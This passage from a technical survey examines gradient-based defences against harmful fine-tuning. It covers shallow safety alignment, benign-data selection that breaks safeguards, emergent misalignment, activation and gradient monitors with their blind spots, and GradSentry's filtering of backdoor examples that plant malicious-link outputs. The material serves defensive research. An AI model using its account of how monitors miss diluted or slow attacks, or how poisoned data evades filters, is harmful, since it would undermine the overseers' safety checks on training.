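Software can also examine a batch before using it. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) built OPAL, a system in which a language-model agent inspects the statistics of a training run and rewrites the optimizer's code during the run. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and inserted four stretches of random images with random labels, without telling the agent. This is closer to an attack than multiplying the gradients is, because the data itself was bad.

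The model lost 50 and 66 percentage points of test accuracy in the first two stretches, about as much as models trained with conventional optimizers. Meanwhile, the agent tried reducing the influence of high losses, then replaced that with clipping, and finally wrote a gate that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean batches. After the agent tuned the gate, accuracy fell by 12 points in the third stretch and did not fall in the fourth. Models trained with conventional optimizers, including several with clipping and one designed to resist gradient spikes, still lost between 28 and 76 points in each of those two stretches. Clipping does not stop a gradient of normal length that points in a harmful direction.

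The gate relies on the training loss, a signal the controller was designed to avoid. It worked here because a model cannot predict random labels, so the loss on those batches was far above normal. Fluent harmful answers may not produce such a high loss, but a batch in an unfamiliar language might. Because the gate compares each batch with recent clean ones, it could keep excluding the new language indefinitely.

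The agent also had to see the corruption before it could design a defence, and the model lost most of its accuracy twice in the meantime. A provider could reuse a finished gate on later jobs, but the first attack of a new kind would probably succeed. The result needs repeating because Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once.

Two of their other runs, both training image generators on ordinary data, are directly relevant to gradient alarms. In one, the agent added a guard that reduced the learning rate whenever the gradient norm exceeded three times its average. It later found that one noisy layer had caused nearly all the reductions, so it changed the guard to ignore that layer. In the other, the agent traced 17 of the 18 gradient spikes in its log to the part of the network that encodes how far the image generation has progressed. It then gave each group of weights its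 own clipping limit, based on that group's recent gradient norms, so that a spike in one group no longer shrank the updates to the others.

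## Gradient norms of harmful and harmless examples

A gradient alarm can detect a fine-tuning attack only if harmful examples produce unusual gradients. In a conventionally aligned chat model they tend to, at least at first, because the model assigns a high probability to refusing, while the training data contains a compliant answer. But plenty of harmless data also contains answers to which the model assigns a low probability.

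### The first words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, in batches of 64, and measured the loss and gradient norm at each token position in the answers. Both were much larger for the first few tokens than for the rest.

On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of the model's replies started with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A compliant answer therefore opens with words to which the model assigns very low probability. Later words are easier to predict from the ones before them, even when the content is harmful.

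Surprising tokens usually produce large gradients because of how a language model computes its loss. The model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token gets probability p, the gradient of its loss with respect to the scores has a length between 1 − p and √2 (1 − p). For p = 0.9 that is between 0.10 and 0.14, and for p = 0.001 it is between about 1.0 and 1.41. Multiplying this vector by a matrix of derivatives gives the gradient for the weights. The matrix varies from case to case, so a less probable token does not always produce a larger weight gradient.

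The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests before the attack, 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Kumar and colleagues' alarm needs 25 norms to compute its starting values, so this attack would have been over before the alarm was ready.

Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the same model on two harmless datasets, one for turning questions into database queries (SQL) and one for summarising conversations. The model had learned to open its helpful replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the replies in these datasets start directly with the answer. The first few tokens again had large gradients, and after ten steps the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% with the SQL data and to 22.1% with the summaries. After more than 600 steps the rates were 14.9% and 25.5%, so the first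 ten steps accounted for about 90% and 86% of the increase, respectively.

The same datasets hardly affected another model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, which went from 1.8% to 2.8% with the SQL data and to 2.0% with the summaries. The damage a harmless dataset does to safety evidently depends on the model as well as the data.

To test whether the early tokens really matter, Qi and colleagues changed the training loss so that it resists large changes there. The new loss multiplies each token's gradient by a weight

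w_t = 2 / (1 + (q_t / p_t)^β_t)

where p_t is the aligned model's probability for the token, q_t is the fine-tuned model's probability and β_t sets the strength of the constraint. The weight starts at 1, when the two models are identical. With β_t = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, it falls to about 0.02 once the fine-tuned model considers the token ten times as likely as the aligned model does. With β_t = 0.1, the setting for all tokens after the fifth, it is still 0.89 at that point.

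The constraint cut the success rate of the harmful-examples attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. With the weak setting on every token, the attack still succeeded 86.2% of the time, which is good evidence that most of the effect comes from the first few tokens. The constraint also reduced the damage done by the conversation summaries from 23.4% to 3.2%, with little loss of quality, but it lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics after fine-tuning from 41.7% to 37.4%. A provider can apply it to every job without first deciding which ones are attacks.

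### Alignment can reverse the signal

*Antibody* compares the gradient norms of harmful and harmless examples at the start of fine-tuning, in models aligned by two methods. After conventional alignment, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests, harmful examples had larger norms than harmless ones. After the paper's own alignment method, they had smaller norms. The paper plots the distributions but does not report how many harmful examples any threshold would detect.

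The reversal is deliberate. Write L(θ) for the average loss on a set of harmful examples. *Antibody* adds a penalty on how far this loss could fall if the weights moved by a small distance ρ:

S(θ) = L(θ) − (lowest L within distance ρ of θ)

For a small ρ, the lowest nearby loss is roughly L(θ) minus ρ times the norm of L's gradient, so the penalty S(θ) is roughly ρ times that norm. Minimising the penalty therefore makes the gradients on harmful data small almost by definition. The model still learns to refuse, so it continues to give harmful answers a low probability. Presumably the training has changed the matrix of derivatives so that the weights have less influence on the scores of the tokens in those answers.

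Unusually high gradient norms would be the wrong trigger for an alarm on a model aligned this way. A provider has to measure the norms of known harmful and harmless examples on its own model, and repeat this whenever it changes its alignment method.

Small gradients don't make harmful examples safe to train on either. In one test, the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics. After fine-tuning, a conventionally aligned model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of test prompts. The flattening penalty alone reduced this to 13.0%. Adding a weighting scheme during fine-tuning and extra training on refusals reduced it to 1.2%.

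Booster, an earlier defence, uses a penalty of the same form at constant strength, so it probably also shrinks harmful gradients, although *Antibody* doesn't report Booster's gradient norms. With the harmful share of training examples fixed at 20%, Booster's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.6% with 500 examples to 44.5% with 2,500. More examples mean more updates, so small gradients can add up further.

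### Large gradients in harmless data

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples that most damage a model's safety in Dolly, a public dataset of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. They computed each example's gradient norm on the aligned model, then fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways. This table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model answered harmfully afterwards.

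| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Closest to the median norm | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Highest norms | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the highest gradient norms did the most damage in both models. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples with the Qwen model, the highest-norm examples were mostly unusual in form, not content.

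| Group | Mean gradient norm | Mean loss per token | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low norm | 1.35 | 1.67 | 201.7 |
| Moderate norm | 3.89 | 2.33 | 54.6 |
| High norm | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 |

Many of the high-norm examples were classification tasks or questions with short factual answers. A chat model tends to reply at length, so it assigns a low probability to a bare label. A loss of 5.23 per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.5% for each correct token.

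Averaging makes the effect stronger. An example's loss is usually the mean over the tokens in its answer. Three surprising tokens at the start make up a quarter of a 12-token answer but only 1.5% of a 200-token one. A short answer can therefore have a large gradient just because few predictable tokens follow its opening to lower the average.

Bach and colleagues used this finding to filter training examples. For each batch, the software first discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean. It then computes the gradient norms of the remaining examples and trains on those whose norms are closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the original batch, or six examples from a batch of 32.

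They tested the filter on three models that learned four harmless tasks in sequence. Averaged over the four stages, the Qwen2.5 model gave harmful answers to 36.7% of requests with ordinary training and 10.2% with the filter. Some of this improvement comes from training on less data, so random selection, which gave 31.1%, is a fairer comparison. Llama-3.1 averaged 44.2% with ordinary training, 18.3% with the filter and 31.9% with random selection. The rates varied widely between stages, but the filter had the lowest average for all three models.

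Clipping barely helped, reducing the rate for Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%, probably because it leaves the relative influence of the examples in a batch unchanged. The filter instead removes examples before the software combines them. But every dataset in these experiments was harmless, so the results do not show how the filter would perform against an attacker.

An attacker can also use this kind of selection. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ranks harmless examples by self-influence, a measure of how much training on an example reduces the loss on that same example. With a small learning rate η, one plain gradient step reduces the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the example's gradient, so self-influence is the squared gradient norm.

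Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked examples made it considerably more harmful, but over 90% of those examples had very short answers, and the resulting model was terse and not very useful. The team then adjusted the ranking to favour longer answers. An automated judge rated the harmfulness of the models from 1 to 5. The original model scored 1.18, and a copy trained on 100 openly harmful examples scored 3.55. Models trained on 100 harmless examples chosen by the adjusted ranking scored 3.71 with Dolly and 3.47 with Alpaca, another public instruction dataset. Models trained on 100 random examples scored 1.21 with Dolly and 1.13 with Alpaca.

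Two common moderation tools flagged few of the selected examples. The examples also weakened other models' safeguards. They had a noticeable effect even when they made up only 1% of a 2,000-example set, and the effect was larger with smaller batches. An alarm on gradient norms might catch the short examples that the first score selected. The adjusted score also favours longer examples, so the ones it selects need not have extreme norms. Adding as few as five examples from a safety dataset consistently reduced the harm.

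### Slow drift

Harmless fine-tuning can also wear down a model's safeguards gradually. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked the weights of three models as they trained on Dolly and Alpaca. For each model, the researchers first fine-tuned a separate copy on harmful data. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's, scaled to length one, gives a danger direction V. They then measured how far the harmless training had moved the model in that direction:

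d(t) = (θ_t − θ_0) · V

Here θ_0 is the starting model and θ_t is the model at step t. In all six combinations of model and dataset, d(t) rose steadily and safety declined. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, d(t) rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while an automated safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. After that, d(t) rose more slowly, but the safety score fell below 1.0.

This differs from the pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where most of the damage occurred in the first ten steps. The training methods may explain some of the difference, since the drift experiments used LoRA and a low learning rate to get smooth trajectories. A provider therefore can't assume that a job is safe because its first few steps were, or because the weight changes have slowed.

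The same paper proposes SQSD, a score for the risk of each training example. SQSD takes the update that the example would cause and rescales it to length one in each part of the network. The score rises the more this update points in the danger direction and falls the more it points in a safety direction, which comes from training a copy of the model on safety data. Without the rescaling, examples with short answers would get high scores whether or not they do much damage.

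To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the Dolly examples, took five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each. If the score is good, the rate of harmful answers should fall from the first group to the last.

| Ranking method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
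| SQSD without rescaling | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% |
| Adjusted self-influence (Guan and colleagues) | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |

With Alpaca, the adjusted self-influence score ordered these groups incorrectly for the same model. The group with the highest predicted risk produced a rate of 2.9%, and the group with the lowest predicted risk produced a rate of 25.8%.

These results count against Bach and colleagues' claim that larger gradients consistently mean more damage, but they don't test it directly, because neither of the failed rankings used the norm alone. One also measures direction, and the other gives longer examples higher scores. The evidence so far suggests that the norm is a rough guide to which kinds of data are risky for a given model, but an unreliable way to rank individual examples. SQSD did better, and its rates fell steadily in 10 of 12 tests,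 but it requires the provider to construct danger and safety directions first.

### Danger and intent

A gradient can help determine whether a training example is dangerous to train on, but it can't establish whether the person who supplied it meant harm. Guan and colleagues took their examples from datasets that honest developers use. Anyone who uploads the whole of Dolly uploads those same examples, which produce exactly the same gradients on the same model.

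A provider's error rates depend on whether it is trying to detect dangerous data or attacks. Suppose a service runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are attacks and another 100 come from honest customers whose data happens to damage safety. An alarm that flags exactly those 110 jobs detects dangerous data without error, but its precision for attacks is only 9%, and it wrongly flags about 10% of the honest customers as attackers.

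Papers on fine-tuning attacks often define them without reference to intent. The threat model in *Antibody*, for instance, covers harmful examples that a user includes "intentionally or unintentionally". Such a definition is reasonable for a defence that only reduces the influence of certain examples, because an honest customer also benefits from a model that keeps its safeguards. It is not enough for deciding whether to suspend an account, which requires other evidence, such as the customer's history or signs that someone picked the examples for their effect.

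The distinction also affects what the provider does after a rollback. If the data came from an attacker, the provider can refuse to continue the job. An honest customer still wants a model that can write database queries, so the provider has to train again with a different method, such as one that constrains the first few tokens or mixes in safety examples.

An attacker may also intend harm without causing any, because the model's alignment withstands the harmful examples they submit. A test for damage would correctly find none, but the provider might still want to know about the attempt, since the attacker could return with a more effective one.

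### One harmful example in a batch of 32

Training software normally logs the norm of the whole batch's gradient, so a single harmful example can go unnoticed even if its own gradient is unusually large. The batch gradient is an average over the B examples in the batch:

g = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_B) / B

Suppose a batch of 32 contains one harmful example with a gradient norm of 4, when a typical norm is 1. Averaging divides its gradient by 32, so it can add at most 4/32 = 0.125 to the norm of the batch gradient. If the standard alarm's moving standard deviation is 0.10, the harmful example raises the alarm's score by at most 1.25, half of the 2.5 needed to trigger it.

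A harmful gradient adds the full 0.125 to the batch norm only if it points in the same direction as the average of the others. If 32 harmless gradients of norm 1 all point the same way, the batch norm is 1. Replacing one of them with a harmful gradient of norm 4 at right angles to the rest lowers the batch norm to about 0.98. If all the gradients are at right angles to one another, the same replacement raises the batch norm from 0.18 to 0.21. A harmful example may therefore raise or lower the batch norm, depending on the other examples.

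Several harmful examples in one batch are easier to detect than one. Their gradients are probably similar, since they all make a compliant opening more likely, so they would tend to reinforce each other. Smaller batches also dilute each example less. In a batch of eight, the same harmful example could add as much as 0.5 to the norm, although the norms of harmless batches would also vary more.

Some software averages over all the tokens in a batch instead of over the examples, which dilutes short answers even more. For example, a batch might contain a 12-token answer with a gradient norm of 16.8 and 31 answers of 200 tokens each. If every example counts equally, the short answer contributes a vector of length 0.52 to the batch gradient. If every token counts equally, it contributes only about 0.03, because it has 12 of the 6,212 tokens.

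Measuring each example's norm separately avoids the dilution but still produces many false alarms. A norm four times the typical value is not rare in harmless data. In the Dolly audit, the mean norm of the high group was 4.3 times that of the moderate group. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful example here would also flag many harmless short answers.

### When to measure each example, and what it costs

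Providers may want to measure gradient norms per example when harmful examples are a minority in each batch, or when they need to find and delete particular examples before retraining after a rollback. If most of every batch is harmful, dilution is not a problem, and providers can compare the batch norms with those from earlier harmless jobs on the same model.

The main difficulty in measuring each example's gradient norm is that training software adds the examples' gradients together as it computes them, without storing each one. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, storing them separately would take 14 GB per example and 448 GB for a batch of 32. With LoRA and 40 million trained weights, it would take only 80 MB per example and about 2.6 GB for the batch.

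It is also possible to compute the norms without storing the gradients. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, let a_t be the input at token t and b_t the gradient of the loss with respect to the output at that token. The squared gradient norm for one example is then

‖g‖² = Σ_s Σ_t (a_s · a_t)(b_s · b_t)

where both sums run over the example's tokens. The software adds up these values across layers and takes the square root. This saves memory, but comparing every pair of tokens becomes expensive for long examples.

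Bach and colleagues report that their filter increased computation by 51%, even though its first stage let it skip computing gradients for about 32% of the examples. A provider with the complete file could instead measure every example's gradient norm once, on the aligned model, before training begins. This takes about as much computation as one pass through the data, so it adds roughly a third to a job with three passes and a tenth to a job with ten. It will take longer if the software has to process the examples one at a time, because that uses the hardware less efficiently.

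Measuring gradient norms before training also helps because the signal is likely to fade as the attack succeeds. As the model learns a harmful answer, it assigns that answer a higher probability, and the answer's gradient shrinks. A developer who trains on a continuous stream of data can't measure it all in advance, but can keep a copy of the original aligned model and measure new examples on that.

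The weighting scheme in *Antibody* does not need per-example gradients. For each training example, it compares the model's probability of giving the supplied answer with its probability of giving a standard refusal, and reduces the example's influence if the refusal is relatively likely. This increased fine-tuning time from 0.26 to 0.46 hours and memory use from 40.1 to 42.5 GB. The special alignment beforehand took 5.8 hours instead of 1.0, but a provider has to do it only once per model. The comparison also measures the model's tendency to refuse more directly than a gradient norm does, since the model may assign a low probability to a bare database query without being likely to refuse the request.

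## Gradient norms when training data switches between harmful and safe

A provider that logs only the batch norm cannot pick out individual harmful examples, but it might still notice when the data as a whole turns harmful. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful advice, then safe advice, then harmful advice again, and found that the gradient norm jumped at both switches.

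### Emergent misalignment

The harmful advice in that experiment causes emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved toxically on general prompts unrelated to code. Training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, did not have this effect.

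How often the effect occurs depends on the model and the data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both of their runs. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models they tried, although their test questions about harm and safety overlap with the subject of that advice.

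Tests of refusal can miss this kind of damage. Rao and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, but their responses to harmful requests hardly changed, so there was no strong signal on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. A probe set that pairs harmful requests with refusals would probably miss the damage too.

### The switching experiment

Rao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. Their dataset had 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one written by GPT-4o. The paper gives a batch size of 2 but also describes five steps as 40 examples, so each step apparently used eight. At that rate, one pass through the data takes 750 steps, close to the length of each phase.

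The gradient norm spiked near step 700, when the data switched from risky to safe, and near step 1,400, when it switched back. It also spiked near step 200, in the middle of the first risky phase, but the paper calls this spike spurious. Norms were lower overall in the safe phase than in the two risky ones.

A spike at both switches is expected, given how the loss works. After 700 steps of risky advice, the model gives cautious answers a lower probability than before, so the first cautious answers produce large gradients. After 700 steps of safe advice, the same happens with the first risky answers.

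The lower norms in the safe phase are harder to explain. Rao and colleagues raise the possibility that the model resists misalignment, so risky data requires larger updates, and that it returns to safe behaviour more easily. A gradual decline over training does not fully explain the low values, because the norm rose again in the third phase. But if the optimizer was Adam-type, as is usual in fine-tuning, a larger gradient does not necessarily mean a larger update.

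Answer length is at least as good an explanation. The team found that its safe answers were significantly longer than the risky ones, and longer answers tend to have smaller gradients, as in the Dolly audit. If the gradients of T tokens all have norm a and point in unrelated directions, their average has norm a/√T. *In Good GRACEs* (2025), a paper on choosing models to learn from, measured a slower decline, roughly proportional to 1/log T, and cites a similar observation in *LESS* (2024), a paper on data selection. Going from 50 to 100 tokens would lower the norm by 29% under the first rule and 15% under the second.

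Answer length can affect gradient norms enough to derail training. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) rewards a model based on the gradient norm of its own answers, with a √T correction for length. Without the correction, a model with 3 billion weights wrote longer and longer answers until its accuracy collapsed.

Rao and colleagues later made the safe answers about as long as the risky ones, but they did not report how this changed the gradient norms. Until someone repeats the measurement with matched lengths, the lower norms are weak evidence that a model resists harmful data.

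### How far to trust the spikes

The plotted norms come from one model, one dataset, one order of phases and one LoRA configuration. The paper does not report the number of random seeds. The experiments also included training in the order safe, risky, safe and training with a much smaller LoRA adapter, but the paper shows no gradient norms for those runs.

The paper also does not report whether the optimizer state or the learning-rate schedule restarted at each switch. Its plots of behaviour count steps from zero in every phase, so each phase may have been a separate job. A restart could not affect the first gradient after a switch, which depends only on the current weights and the new batch, but it could affect later ones. A fresh Adam optimizer moves almost every weight by a full learning rate on its first step, and a restarted schedule might suddenly raise a rate that had decayed almost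 to zero. Spikes that last only one step were therefore caused by the data, but a restart may have contributed to longer ones.

The experiment has no control that switches from one harmless dataset to another with the same treatment of the optimizer, so it can't show whether the spikes were larger than those from a benign shift.

### An alarm that fires at the repair

Suppose a provider had run the standard z-score alarm on this job with a threshold low enough to catch all three spikes, and had restored the latest checkpoint from before each spike.

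| Spike near step | Change in the data | What the rollback restores |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | A model partly trained on risky advice |
| 700 | Risky to safe | A model trained on risky advice for a whole phase |
| 1,400 | Safe to risky | A model retrained on safe advice |

Only the last rollback would help. The one near step 700 would undo the start of a repair. If the software then skipped the batches around the spike, as some pretraining teams do, it would also discard safe examples. The alarm detects that the data has changed but not whether the change is for better or worse.

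The provider could instead check where the norm settles after the spike, since it settled lower on safe data than on risky data. But if answer length explains the difference, a harmless switch from long essays to short labels would look like an attack. The direction of the norm's change also depends on the model. After the special alignment in *Antibody*, harmful examples had smaller gradients than harmless ones.

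The direction of a gradient may be more informative than its length. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to code from models that insecure code had already misaligned. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. The AUROC for telling insecure from secure examples was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, not far above chance. The harmful answers need not come from a misaligned model, since Reddy and colleagues also used the method with unsafe answers from an existing dataset.

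Nghiem and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison of harmful and safe data, but measured internal activations instead of gradients. They took risky answers about extreme sports, had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt, and trained separate copies of four models on the two sets. In the Llama and Qwen models, safe training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as dangerous training did, so the size of the movement distinguished the two poorly. A monitor that used the pattern of movement across seven traits, such as honesty and harmlessness, missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

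### When behaviour changes but the data does not

A model's behaviour can change long after its training data changes. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout 40-step training runs on insecure code. In both runs of the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint was at step 8, when the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint.

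That is encouraging for rollback, because restoring a checkpoint from partway through the job could save most of the fine-tuning. But the right checkpoint is hard to find. The researchers identified it by comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code, which a provider would not have. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no checkpoint from before that point retained 90% of the task performance.

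A spike in the gradient norm at the moment of change would help locate the checkpoint, but the evidence for one is mixed. According to Rao and colleagues, Edward Turner and colleagues reported such a spike in 2025, along with a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, in a deliberately simple setup with a minimal LoRA adapter. Rao and colleagues trained on the same risky financial advice, and the only clear spike they found within a phase was the one near step 200.

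They also looked for a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA weights, using a measure from Turner's team. If v_t is the vector of adapter weights at step t, the measure is

c_t = cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. It is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have reversed. It jumped near step 200 in the first risky phase, but not in the later phases, where it rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The team saw no link between the jump and misaligned behaviour. This negative result is less secure than it sounds, because the jump occurred with the minimal adapter and the paper compares it with the behaviour of models trained with the larger one.

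There may be no sudden event to detect, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually increased steadily as the training loss fell. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, some with restarts, and none produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same or lower loss. Restarting the schedule at each switch therefore probably made little difference to how misaligned Rao's models became, though it could have affected their gradient norms.

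Training loss is a poor way to detect such gradual change. In tests by Nghiem and colleagues, a monitor based on it missed 47.0% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 15.9% of safe ones. One reason may be that alignment is a small part of what changes. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an analysis that attributed only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour to alignment, with changes in style and persona peaking earlier. A single number for the whole update would therefore mostly reflect changes unrelated to alignment.

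Rao and colleagues think emergent misalignment exists but is more brittle than earlier work implied. At first, five steps of safe data seemed to realign the model, and a second round of risky data barely affected it. Once the answers had similar lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. They also think changes in gradient norm did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

### The cold-start problem

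In the switching experiment, the attack on the original aligned model began at step 0, so there was no switch to detect at its start. The standard alarm would have taken its baseline from risky data and later flagged the safe data as anomalous. A customer who uploads a harmful file creates the same situation.

The provider could compute a clean baseline from the gradient norms of 25 batches of its own trusted data, run on the aligned model before the job starts. But then every job begins with a switch from the provider's data to the customer's. A customer whose data contains database queries or an unfamiliar language may trigger the alarm as easily as an attacker, so solving the cold start this way still requires telling a benign shift from a malicious one.

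A developer who trains continually has a similar problem if an earlier attack went unnoticed, because the next round then starts from a harmful model. Nghiem and colleagues tested their activation monitor, which measures movement away from the starting model, and found that it never raised an alarm when that model was already misaligned. Recalibrating it helped only if they also raised the threshold for a dangerous checkpoint from 6% misaligned answers to about 22%. Even then, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others. The baseline should therefore come from the last model that the developer has good reason to trust, which may not be the latest one.

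### Baselines from earlier jobs

A provider that has run many jobs on the same model can compare a new job with the earlier ones. This doesn't require a clean start, but customers' data varies so much that the normal range is wide.

In the earlier example of the standard alarm, the norm averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10 from step to step, so a norm of 1.20 scored 4.0. If the average norm also varies between customers, with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard deviation for a single batch from an unknown customer is

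√(0.10² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.32

The same norm of 1.20 now scores only about 1.3. Averaging the first 25 norms of the new job hardly helps, because it reduces the variation between steps but not between customers.

Differences in answer length alone could produce much of that spread. *LESS* lists four ordinary training datasets whose answers average 31, 53, 91 and 212 tokens. If norms were exactly proportional to 1/log T, the dataset with the shortest answers would have norms about 56% higher than the one with the longest. The provider could correct for length, or compare each job only with others of the same language and type. With the second approach, each group would contain fewer past jobs, and an attacker could partly choose which group to join.

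A monitor also has to be calibrated for the model and training method it will be used on. When Nghiem and colleagues applied a monitor calibrated on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to a Qwen model with 14 billion, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating on the larger model reduced the misses to 16.4%. In longer runs, an alarm based only on how far the activations had moved along their main direction of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints from harmless training. Accounting for the step number cut this to 0–2.8%, depending on the model. Gradient norms probably need a similar adjustment, since they also change over a run.

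Harmless jobs are not enough for calibration. The activation monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when all the harmful-advice datasets were removed from its calibration data, and 68.0% when the extreme-sports data was removed too, which left few examples of serious misalignment for most of the models. A provider that has only recorded harmless jobs can estimate how often a threshold would cause false alarms, but it has to run attacks on its own model to find out how many attacks would stay below that threshold.

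## Filtering fine-tuning data by other gradient features

Two gradients can have the same norm but push the model in opposite directions. Three methods from 2026 therefore use information beyond the norm. GradSentry measures how widely an example's gradient spreads across directions, while GradShield and SimpleLoRIF measure whether it points towards unsafe behaviour. All three methods filter the data rather than raise an alarm. They score every training example and remove the worst, so that training can go ahead on the rest.

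### Measuring the spread of a gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look for backdoor examples in the gradient of the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Let h_t be the internal state at token t, p_t the vector of predicted probabilities, and e_t a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient for one example is then

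G = Σ_t (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens that count towards the loss. Each token adds a matrix with a single direction.

The software scores each example before fine-tuning begins:

1. It computes G and, to save time, keeps only the first eighth of the rows and of the columns.
2. It finds the 16 largest singular values, σ_1 to σ_16, which give the strength of the matrix along its main independent directions.
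3. It divides each singular value by their total to get shares q_1 to q_16.
4. It computes the entropy of the shares and divides it by the largest possible value: H = −(Σ_j q_j log q_j) / log 16.

H is close to 0 when one direction dominates and reaches 1 when all 16 are equally strong. With only four singular values, the divisor is log 4 instead. Values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 then give shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and H is 0.51. Values of 3, 3, 2 and 2 give shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and H is 0.99. Making a gradient ten times longer doesn't change H, because the shares stay the same. The gradient norm is the root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is 8.1 for the first gradient and 5.1 for the second. A norm alarm is therefore more likely to flag the first gradient, while the entropy filter is more likely to flag the second.

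To set the threshold, the software draws a smooth curve of the distribution of scores in the file. The threshold is the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, the threshold is 0.7.

### Results on backdoors

Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on four question-answering datasets, with 3,401 training examples in WebQA and 5,000 in each of the others. They poisoned 10% of the examples with one of four triggers: rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words scattered over several parts of the input, or a biblical writing style. Every attack taught the model to add an invitation to click a malicious link. Without a defence, Llama-2-7B produced the planted output for 50% to 99.5% of triggered inputs. After filtering, it never did so in any of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger.

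The filter caught every poisoned example, but its precision varied by dataset. The paper reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which was above 97% on three datasets and between 69.7% and 73.4% on WebQA. At a 100% detection rate, the WebQA scores correspond to a precision of 54% to 58%. The filter therefore removed about 250 to 300 of roughly 3,060 harmless examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. On files with no poisoned examples, it removed 10.6% of WebQA and less than 1% of each other dataset.

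Catching every poisoned example may not have been necessary to stop the attacks. GraCeFul, an earlier filter that groups examples with similar gradients, missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples in WebQA and removed no harmless ones, but the attacks failed completely. On the clean version of WebQA, however, GraCeFul discarded nearly half the data, and its F1 fell to 50% or less when more than half the examples were poisoned. Zhao and colleagues' filter, which scores each example separately, caught every poisoned example at poison rates from 1% to 90%.

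Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion weights, or less than two minutes for all of WebQA.

### The choice of layer and the length of the answer

The method's performance depends heavily on which layer the gradient comes from. F1 was 99.8% at the output layer. In the layer just before it, some modules reached about 99%, but another reached only 19%. Several modules in early and middle layers had an F1 of about 18% and a detection rate of 100%, which is the result of flagging every example. At a poison rate of 10%, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1, or 18.2%.

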